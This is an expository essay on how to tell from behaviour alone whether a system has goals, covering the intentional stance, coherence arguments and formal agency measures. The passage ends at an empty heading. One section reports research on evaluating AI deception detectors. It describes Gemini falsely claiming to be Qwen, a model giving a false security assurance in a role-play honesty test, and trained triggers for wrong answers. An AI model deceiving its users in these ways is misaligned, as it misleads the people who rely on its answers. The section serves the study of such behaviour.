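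The third premise needs a small change for things that can stop. A fuse carries current until there is a surge, and then it melts. If the scoring stops when the fuse melts, a fuse that didn't melt would lose one point but then gain points for years, so it would outscore the real one. Awarding no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this. With this change, the first three premises are hard to fault, at least for systems that involve no chance, so anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject the fourth.

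The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah did not invent this construction, but he made it well known in 2018 when he used it to reply to an argument about coherence. If someone would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana, a trader could repeat the cycle indefinitely and collect threepence each time. According to coherence arguments, an agent without this weakness must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people inferred that a very capable AI system would therefore pursue some goal relentlessly.

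Shah objected that the inference fails because a robot that only twitches also maximises some utility function. Even the fruit trader's victim might prefer histories with a lot of swapping. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It calls the argument technically sound but argues that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the same reasoning to past behaviour. Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

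Shah's second premise contradicts the *possible* reading. He left "goal-directed" as an intuitive notion and took it as obvious that a twitching robot is not goal-directed. Given the construction, either everything has goals or maximising a utility function is not enough to have a goal. The second seems much easier to accept. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with Shah about what coherence implies, but also used a narrower notion of a goal. For Grace, a goal-directed system consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and a record of the system's exact actions is an odd outcome to favour.

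### The formal version

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) developed a mathematical framework for proving results of this kind. They asked what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and left open whether a "true" agent needs anything more. The proofs are in their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

They describe a system's behaviour by a *transducer*, a policy that may involve chance. Formally, it is a pair $(p, t)$. $p$ gives the probability of each possible next output, and $t$ takes the output that occurred and the input that arrived, and returns a new transducer for the system's behaviour from then on. For example, when McCarthy's thermostat has the heat on and the room is at 20 degrees, its transducer gives the signal "on" with probability 1. If the next reading is 21, $t$ returns a transducer whose next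 signal is "off". Neither $p$ nor $t$ refers to anything inside the thermostat.

The other half of the framework is the *teleo-environment*, a transducer that faces the opposite way. It takes the system's outputs as its inputs and sends back readings. At each step it also produces a signal for success or no success, which the system never receives. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a teleo-environment $\varepsilon$ if, for every other policy $\pi'$,

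$$\Pr(\text{success at least once} \mid \pi, \varepsilon) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{success at least once} \mid \pi', \varepsilon)$$

Requiring success "at least once" suits a dog fetching a ball better than a thermostat, but it can also express continuing goals. For example, the environment could secretly pick one minute of the winter at random, and success could mean that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees in that minute. The policy most likely to succeed is the one that keeps the room in that range for the most minutes on average.

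McGregor and colleagues consider it permissible to attribute a goal and beliefs to a system if its policy is optimal for the corresponding teleo-environment. The teleo-environment represents the world as the system supposedly takes it to be, which need not resemble its actual world. For example, a moth that spirals into a lamp may be behaving optimally for a world in which the bright light is the moon.

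Their most general result is that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though that attribution may be trivial. For example, in a world where success is equally likely whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, including tossing a coin.

A stricter test is whether some teleo-environment makes the policy *uniquely* optimal, so that anyone who knew the goal and beliefs could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues proved that the policies that pass are exactly the deterministic ones, those involving no chance. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its probability of success is an average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, the policies in it must be optimal too, so it isn't uniquely optimal. For a deterministic policy, we can always imagine a world in which any departure from it rules out any later success. Suppose a coin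 is flipped every minute until our unkicked stone first moves, and the stone succeeds if any flip lands heads. If it never moves, it is certain to succeed eventually, but if it moves after $n$ flips, its chance of success is only $1 - 2^{-n}$, so lying still is uniquely optimal.

They also worked out how attributed beliefs can change over time, and found that it can be sensible to act as if something unlikely were true. Suppose a stranded climber radios for help once and hears nothing back. There is a 90% chance that the call got through, in which case a second call on channel A would also get through. If the first call failed, only channel B will work. The climber needs just one call to succeed, so the sensible choice is channel B. It probably won't work, but if the first call got through, help is already on its way.

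An observer who updates the climber's beliefs in the ordinary way, on what the climber has done and heard, will expect the climber to choose A. To keep the attribution consistent, the observer must also condition on success not having happened yet, which reduces the probability of the first world from 0.9 to 0. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible sequence of outputs and inputs, the policy that remains is optimal for the teleo-environment updated by value-laden filtering. We can also avoid value-laden filtering by choosing a different attribution at the start, one in which success can happen only once, and then ordinary updating works. The climber behaves identically either way, so we can't tell from the behaviour which kind of updating is "really" going on.

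These results assume that a system is compared with every possible policy. Some of them change when it is compared only with policies that have the same limitations. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember having passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. A driver who turns off with probability $q$ at each exit succeeds with probability $q(1-q)$, which is greatest when $q$ is one half, so tossing a coin is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. But the updating rule no longer holds for this driver. After the first exit, turning off for certain is optimal under the updated goal and beliefs, yet the driver still tosses a coin.

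McGregor and colleagues describe the result about deterministic systems as, in a sense, a no-go theorem. Agents can't be detected by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal, because stones and clocks also pass that test. Requiring the behaviour to be uniquely optimal is no better, because a poker player who bluffs at random would fail.

However, the theorems do not show that all attributions are equally good. The framework only separates permissible attributions from impermissible ones, and McGregor and colleagues say that it lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They doubt that anyone will ever find it useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying the agent believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. So they have refuted the *possible* reading as a way of telling agents from other things, but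 not the *comparative* reading.

### One behaviour, many goals

The opposite problem arises even for systems that everyone would call agents. For example, we have too many models that treat a fox as having goals, and several of them are good.

According to interpretationism, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are roughly the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Each depends on the other, so we can change either one and still explain the same actions by adjusting the other.

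Suppose that a fox can raid a barn or a shed, and that the hens are in one of them. Here are two accounts of what it believes and wants:

| | Chance that hens are in barn / shed | Value of hens in barn / shed | Score for raiding barn / shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks the hens are probably in the barn | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| It has no idea where they are but prefers barn hens | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.6 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.2 |

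Behaviour depends only on the scores, which are the chances multiplied by the values, so both accounts predict that the fox will go to the barn. If there is a dog outside the barn, both predict that the fox will switch to the shed once the dog lowers the barn's score by more than 0.6. If the fox hears clucking from the shed, and that sound is nine times as likely when the hens are there, the shed becomes nine times as attractive relative to the barn on both accounts.

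To tell the two apart, we could let the fox see hens in both buildings at once. On the first account it shouldn't mind which it raids, and on the second it should still prefer the barn. Even then, if it chooses the barn, a defender of the first account can add a belief that hens in sheds are harder to catch. (Competence offers a further way out, since a chess player who always loses might be trying to win and playing badly or trying to lose and playing well.)

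The usual theorems of decision theory derive an agent's utilities almost uniquely from its preferences. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone, and find that very different teleo-environments can specify the same policy. The framework also can't capture some distinctions between beliefs. A child may think that a jar holds seven biscuits and have no opinion about whether the number of biscuits squared is 49. The two claims are true in exactly the same circumstances, so a teleo-environment cannot represent a belief in one without a belief in the other.

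### Can anyone measure whether a system has a goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It mainly criticises a proposal by MacDermott and colleagues to measure a system's goal-directedness by how well we can predict its decisions if we assume it is optimising a given utility function. In the standard example, a mouse in a maze scores high if it keeps taking the best route to some cheese and low if it wanders at random.

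Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases involve a system that can't affect whether the goal is reached. In a maze with no cheese, every route is as good as every other, so a mouse wandering about is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese. The same problem arises if the mouse is replaced by a stone, which cannot move, or the cheese by a black hole, which will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score available, and that whether the mouse can "affect" the goal depends on how we set up the model. This seems the weakest of their arguments. A policy covers every maze, so we can find out what the mouse would do if there were cheese, whereas the stone would not move in any maze.

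Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about granularity is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It might not come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow, or if we swapped it for cream cheese. Any goal we write down is a list of conditions, and we can always write another list with one more condition. They think there is no general way to tell which list the mouse is following.

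They also argue that the calculations become intractable once there is more than one agent. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be wondering the same about it. Models that include this reasoning grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and the simplifying assumptions that avoid this growth also limit which goals we can find.

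They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the measurement problem, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They admit that the classifier may have been at fault, and the experiment was small and used artificial data. It also rather favours the behavioural approach, since anyone could presumably have told the two groups apart by giving them data to sort. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to match language models' internal representations with beliefs and desires are too fragile unless behaviour grounds them.

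Rajcic and Søgaard infer from this that a measurement of goal-directedness describes only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. That is probably right, but it doesn't follow that the measurement isn't objective. Once the framework is fixed, how well a goal predicts the mouse's behaviour is still a fact, as with the thermostat. A quantity can also be objective even if it takes too much computation to calculate. The granularity argument does show that the mouse has no uniquely correct goal. This is a milder version of the problem with Dennett's Ella, whose behaviour supported two rival accounts of her mind, and it gives us no more reason to doubt that the mouse is an agent.

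Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as tools for suitable settings, provided that researchers state their assumptions. They recommend studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many agents instead of trying to identify a single agent's goal.

### Did the language model lie?

Some research on AI systems requires knowing which goal a system has, not just that it has one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines attempts to build tools that would warn people when a language model is strategically deceiving them. Strategic deception here means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. To test such a tool, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and each label is a claim about what the model believes and wants.

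In one of their experiments, they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. When a user then asks the model what it is, it answers that it is Qwen. At least three goal models predict this answer:

- It believes that it is Gemini and wants to mislead the user.
- It believes that it is Gemini and wants to play the part it has been given.
- It believes that it is Qwen and wants to tell the truth.

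Only the first is strategic deception. Smith and colleagues favoured the third because they found it very hard to talk the model out of its new identity, and because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

Other cases suggested role-play. In one scenario from an existing test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as someone writing a story would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed AI safety researchers. In scenarios from this test, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character.

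A third possibility is that a false answer is only a reflex. If developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, the model may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to see whether the dog changes its approach when its owner is obviously sceptical.

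Smith and colleagues think that if we know any two of a subject's beliefs, desires and actions, we can reasonably guess the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs. Its beliefs also change easily with the wording of the prompt, so an experimenter who alters the situation to test a belief may change the belief instead. And when a model only talks, it has no separate actions against which we can check its words. A model that also runs software or sends messages provides better evidence, because its actions can contradict what it says.

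None of this counts against modelling language models as having goals. Smith and colleagues themselves follow Dennett's account of belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version they call objective interpretationism. On their view, a system really has beliefs and desires if and only if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. Similarly, they hold that tectonic plates are real because the best geological theory includes them. If any theory would do, rather than only the best one, the wax and the stone would have desires too.

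### Which goal models should count

One way to exclude the trivial goals is to limit what a goal can be about. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers a world in which only the state at some final time has value. That would exclude the stone's goal of staying where it is. The stone stays wherever it is put, whether in the garden or in the street, and no fixed preference for ending up in one over the other fits both cases. But we also have to exclude goals that value every final state equally, since every policy is optimal for those.

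This restriction still lets in things it should exclude, such as a marble in a bowl, which always ends up at the bottom. It also excludes goals it should allow, such as the thermostat's, which covers the whole winter and not just the last minute, and human goals like keeping a promise or walking the whole of a pilgrimage route. We could relax the restriction to allow these goals, but then we would mostly be adjusting it to match our opinions about particular cases.

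Requiring simplicity works better because most policies have no short goal model. Suppose a system has two possible outputs and has received 20 inputs, each a 0 or a 1. There are $2^{20}$ such input sequences, about a million, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible policies, or ways of choosing an output for each sequence. Fewer than $2^{1001}$ goal models can be written in 1,000 bits or less, so almost none of these policies has a goal model that short. The recipe still gives every policy a goal, but that goal is as long as the policy itself, because writing it down requires listing what the system does.

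Requiring a simple goal model isn't enough to exclude a stone, since "it wants to stay put unless somebody kicks it" is very short. As with Dennett's lectern, though, the device model "it stays put unless somebody kicks it" is just as good and slightly shorter. *Do LLMs have beliefs* makes the general point that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. To count as an agent, a system needs a goal model that does better than the available device models. A trivial goal model never does, because it only adds "it wants to" to a device model.

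A good goal model should also predict cases that we didn't use to construct it. If we apply the recipe only to what a system has done so far, we can't use the result to predict what the system will do next. Applying it to the whole policy gives correct predictions, but only because the policy already specifies what the system will do. By contrast, we might conclude that a thermostat "keeps the room at about 20" after watching it for a week in October, and we could still use that to predict what will happen when somebody leaves a window open in January.

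Observing a system in new situations also rules out some of the goals that could explain its behaviour. For example, we can learn something about what the mouse wants by offering it cream cheese, and about what the language model wants by telling it that it can stop pretending. More than one explanation may still remain, because some combinations of goals and beliefs predict the same behaviour in every situation, and no behavioural test could distinguish them.

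So the *comparative* reading still works, provided that "best" means that a short goal model predicts new cases better than a device model of similar length. On this reading, the stone and the wax are not agents, but the fox is, even if we don't know exactly what it wants. A language model can also count as an agent while researchers disagree about whether it lied. The definition can't settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on which of several goals the language model has.

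## Comparing a goal model with a mechanical one

To apply the *comparative* reading to a record of behaviour, we need to score goal models and device models on the same scale. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds such a scale from ordinary probability theory, as a formal counterpart to Dennett's stances.

### The odds that a system is an agent

Suppose we have a record of a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. Any device model $d$ gives those outputs some probability, $d(y \mid x)$. We don't know which device model is right, so we take a large collection of them, give each a weight $w_d$ so that the weights add up to 1, and average. The result is a mixture:

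$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$$

The goal models form a second mixture. Each utility function $u$ comes with a policy $\pi_u$ that mostly does whatever scores best on $u$:

$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

Before looking at the record, Orseau and colleagues treat "device" and "agent" as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

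$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{\tfrac12 M_g}{\tfrac12 M_g + \tfrac12 M_d} = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The halves cancel, so the odds are $M_g / M_d$, which is how many times more probable the outputs were under the goal models than under the device models.

The word "mostly" matters because a goal model that allowed no mistakes would give probability zero to any record with a mistake in it. So each goal model picks a best output with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other output with probability $\varepsilon$. Nobody knows how error-prone the system is, so the test averages over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If each of $n$ steps has one best move, and the system makes it $k$ times, the average is

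$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{k}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-k}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

For a system that can move in four directions, ten perfect moves therefore get a probability of 1/11. Nine good moves and one bad one get 1/110, or 1/330 if we include which of the three wrong moves it made. Random guessing would produce any particular ten-move record about once in a million tries, so the goal model still predicts the record far better than guessing does after a single mistake.

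### A triangle in a maze

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a small grid with walls, four coloured balloons and a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. They considered four possible goals, one for reaching each balloon. Each device model was a table that gives the triangle's next move based on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations, which makes $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, possible tables without errors.

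The results are negative log likelihoods, $-\ln M$, so a lower number means a better prediction. Assigning equal probability to each of four moves gives $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, per move.

| What the triangle did | Device models | Goal models | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
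| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

To get the odds for the second row by hand, subtract the smaller number from the larger, which leaves 6.85, and undo the logarithm. $e^{6.85}$ is about 940, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 940/941, or 99.9%. (For the wall-follower, the paper also prints the gap as 17.24, though the two likelihoods differ by 25.46. A device wins easily either way.)

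The device mixture has to learn every entry in the table from scratch. The first time a situation comes up, every move gets probability 1/4. If the triangle then always makes the same move in that situation, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on, and the probabilities over six visits multiply to 1/84. A small square circuit goes through only four situations, so six laps have a negative log probability of $4 \ln 84 \approx 17.7$, close to the figure reported for running in circles. A long trip through a maze goes through more situations and often needs different moves in the same one. It therefore takes a long description as a table but a short one as "it is going to the blue balloon", even if the triangle wastes 30 steps on the way.

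Dividing a model's total log loss by $\ln 2$ gives roughly the number of bits needed to record the moves with the help of that model. The straight run takes 16 bits with the goal models and 26 with the device models. This comparison applies to behaviour the compression test that Dennett used on his pictures of dots. It also favours models that predict well, because the loss for each move depends only on the probability that the model gave it beforehand.

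The random walk shows that a high posterior probability doesn't mean a model predicts well. Blind guessing would have given a loss of 138.63, and both mixtures did slightly worse. The test still gives a 92% probability of a device because it considers only two possibilities and divides all the probability between them.

One proposal from online discussion is to measure how accurately a chosen architecture, with suitable settings, predicts a system, instead of deciding whether the system is an agent. The architecture could be a planner with a goal, a look-up table or a learning rule. The measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened. This avoids a forced choice between models because one system can be highly predictable both as a planner and as a table, which seems right for people if determinism is true. However, someone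 still has to decide how small the error must be, and systems are harder to predict in some environments than in others.

### Changing one's mind

In another run, the triangle heads towards one balloon, but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. This is a very inefficient way to pursue any single balloon. The goal models score 92.14 and the device models 64.49, where lower is better, which makes the odds about a trillion to one in favour of a device.

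Orseau and colleagues then let the goal models switch goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The loss fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. With fixed goals, the same moves and priors had favoured the mechanical model.

Allowing for goal switches adds little to a model's penalty if they are rare. For a system that never switches, it adds at most $\ln(t+1)$, which is less than 4 after 50 steps. Each actual switch adds to the penalty too, so the goal models gain little when a system seems to change goals at every step. We judge people similarly. Someone who sets off for the shops and turns back for an umbrella is obviously pursuing goals, but if somebody turned round every few seconds, we would look for another kind of explanation.

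### What the verdict depends on

The equal priors are a choice, and an observer who thinks agents are rare should give the goal model a lower prior. If only one thing in a thousand is an agent, the 940-to-1 evidence from the straight run raises the probability of agency to about 49%. The conclusions from the longer records would hold under almost any reasonable prior.

The list of candidate goals matters more. If it had 400 goals instead of four, each would start with a hundredth of its present weight, and the odds for the straight run would drop from 940 to about 9 if the new goals predicted nothing useful. The list can also be too short. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to describe the wall-follower as wanting to avoid walls, a goal they did not include. Adding it would probably not have changed the verdict, since the mechanical rule "turn right at a wall" is just as short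 and more exact.

Leaving a goal off our list can make us misread less tidy systems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through grids towards a goal square. When a grid contained a key but no door for it to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The detours count as errors if reaching the square is the only goal on our list, but as evidence of a second goal if the list also includes "collect keys".

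The verdict also depends on what the observer knows and can calculate. To score a goal model in the maze, we have to know the whole map and work out the best route from every square, which is easy for a small grid. Orseau and colleagues give a harder example, the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network picks moves without searching ahead, so in one sense it only reacts. To describe it as a device, we would need an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. But a person or machine that can't work out good Go moves can't predict many of the network's moves from that short description.

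### Why a universal prior bounds the gap

We could try to avoid these choices by including every device and every goal that a computer program can describe. A standard method gives each program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that shorter programs count for more. With enough data, such a mixture learns to predict any computable behaviour.

But then the device mixture contains goal models in disguise. Somewhere in it is a program that reads in a goal, works out the best action and outputs it. If this "interpreter" takes $c$ bits, anything that a goal of length $\ell$ predicts, a device of length $\ell + c$ predicts too. So however long we watch,

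$$\frac{M_g}{M_d} \le 2^{c}$$

The trivial utility function gives a similar bound in the other direction, at least for deterministic systems. "Do what this device would do" is a goal, and its description is longer than the device's own by only a constant $c'$. The evidence favouring either description over the other therefore cannot exceed a fixed amount.

That amount need not be small. An interpreter of 500 bits would allow odds of $2^{500}$. But $c$ depends on the programming language, and it could be tiny in a language with planning as a built-in command. The odds that the same fox is an agent rather than a device could therefore be overwhelming in one language and close to even in another. And if the best device model is a program that plans how to catch hens, its better fit is no evidence that the fox lacks a goal. The comparison is meaningful only if the device models don't plan.

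Orseau and colleagues suggest using a prior that also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. Planning is slow, so disguised goal models lose much of their weight. But the prior doesn't penalise the explicit goal models for the time they spend planning, so too many things may now look like agents. The suggested remedy is to penalise goals as well, for instance by giving a goal of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$. There is no obvious reason to choose exactly that penalty, which suggests that some choice will always be left to the observer, who can then calculate the odds.

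### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree instead of a choice between two boxes. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the one that Rajcic and Søgaard criticised, and it scores a goal's predictions against chance. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \hat\pi(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \ln\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

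Here $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for each one, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The candidate policies $\hat\pi$ represent different levels of skill at pursuing $U$. Each achieves a particular average utility and is otherwise as random as possible.

Take a mouse that can go towards some cheese or away from it, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The candidate policies go towards the cheese with probability

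$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is 0 for a mouse that tosses a coin and grows without limit as the mouse becomes more reliable. Suppose that the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best match is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives $2/(2+\tfrac12) = 0.8$. The score is then

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses by coin toss scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it, though they mention that one could add a minus sign.

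They tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the traveller towards it. As they made the policy more random, the score for the true goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it, because more policies reach it by luck. When they used a neural network to find the goal that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the traveller always headed for the nearest goal squares and its behaviour therefore fitted a goal of reaching only those.

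*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes nearly the opposite approach. It draws reward functions at random and treats a policy as more coherent if it is the best policy for more of them. This is hard to calculate because there are far too many reward functions to list, and a tiny change in one can change which policy is best. Coherence in this sense is also different from evidence of a particular goal, since a policy can be the best for many goals without giving us much reason to think it serves any one of them.

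MEG avoids the trivial utility function by restricting what a goal can be about. If a goal could refer to the system's own outputs, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, so the observer has to name some other outcome, such as the mouse's position. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

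Since the observer picks the outcome, a low score may only mean that the observer picked the wrong one. It may also mean that the mouse has a poor sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the second problem by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. Varied behaviour can also be misleading. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* describes artificial agents that aim to take as many different paths as possible. They can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, but their behaviour is far more diverse, and MEG would treat much of that diversity as noise.

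The more serious limitation for the comparative reading is that MEG has no device model. A stone that could be in any of three places a minute from now, and is always in the same one, gets a full score of $\ln 3$ for the goal of staying put. That goal predicts the stone's position much better than chance, but no better than a device model does. MEG measures the evidence for a goal against pure randomness, so we would still have to subtract what a good device model achieves to make the comparison in the triangle test.

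MEG also can't distinguish a goal from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the earlier outcome scores at least as high as the later one. For example, if a fox's choices affect whether it eats only by affecting whether it gets into the barn, getting into the barn scores at least as high as eating, even if the fox only goes in to eat.

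### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

We could test whether a fox is pursuing hens by moving them and seeing whether it changes course. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts a firm, which would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to prices, with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe but would not change if the pipe were wider.

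Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and by going left, with probability 0.30. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left, once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice.

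The full procedure changes one thing at a time, holds everything else fixed and looks for changes in the mouse's rule for choosing. Two further experiments show what the changes are for:

- Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. If it was choosing for the sake of where it ended up, its rule should stop responding to where the cheese is.
- Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, it wanted to be on the right only because of the cheese.

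Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose what is best for them, so the theorem doesn't cover a mouse that learns slowly or badly. Another, roughly, is that no two agents share exactly the same goal. When a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure merges them into a single agent.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the test with the triangle. The first is that compression can't achieve much when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because every policy is already very short. This is a fair point about a single choice between two options, but less so about a whole winter of such choices. The second is that the test uses only a system's actual behaviour, and so may count the rock as an agent. This objection seems weaker, because a sensible set of device models should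 beat a model that gives the rock the goal of blocking the pipe, just as it beats one that gives the stone the goal of staying put. But a record may contain none of the situations that would distinguish a goal from a coincidence.

MacDermott and colleagues admit that MEG has the same weakness, since it scores a system in the circumstances the system normally meets. But they object that the procedure used on the mouse on ice needs somebody to mark which variables in the model stand for rules, such as how slippery the ice is, and which stand for events, such as where the mouse ends up. If we describe essentially the same situation without the variables for rules, the procedure finds no agent. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. For example, if we leave out the cheese, being on the right will look like the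 goal.

### How far this is still behavioural

Experimenters can run these tests without opening up the mouse. (Kenton and colleagues use "mechanisms" to mean the rules that connect events, not the parts inside a system.) When the system detects the change and responds, the test is entirely behavioural. For example, a thermostat might reverse its signal after detecting that the room gets colder whenever it calls for heat. That response is already part of its policy, whereas an ordinary thermostat's policy doesn't include it. The test only picks out one feature of a policy and makes it a condition of agency.

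Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects goes beyond the system's behaviour when the adapting happens somewhere else. A program that has finished learning by trial and error usually has a fixed policy, so it won't adapt to such a change. If its developers had trained it in the altered world, it would have learned a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the finished program. They regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But this makes agency depend partly on history. If training produced one program and a freak accident in copying a file produced another with an identical policy, a behavioural definition would have to treat them alike.

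In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extended the approach to groups and moved it closer to prediction. To exclude goals that value every outcome equally, they call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes in response to some change elsewhere.

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a simple utility function. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed the change had no effect. When each country took the median vote, the error was 0.142, against 1.248 for the baseline. Under the more elaborate Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, it was 0.062 against 1.254. When a randomly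 chosen citizen decided for everyone, treating the countries as agents was worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 against 4.645.

This example is a good use of the comparative reading because the citizens are the same in all three cases. Saying "the country wants less pollution" is useful under one voting rule and worse than useless under another. However, the example was a proof of concept with invented preferences, and the baseline was easy to beat.

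### The thermostat under all three tests

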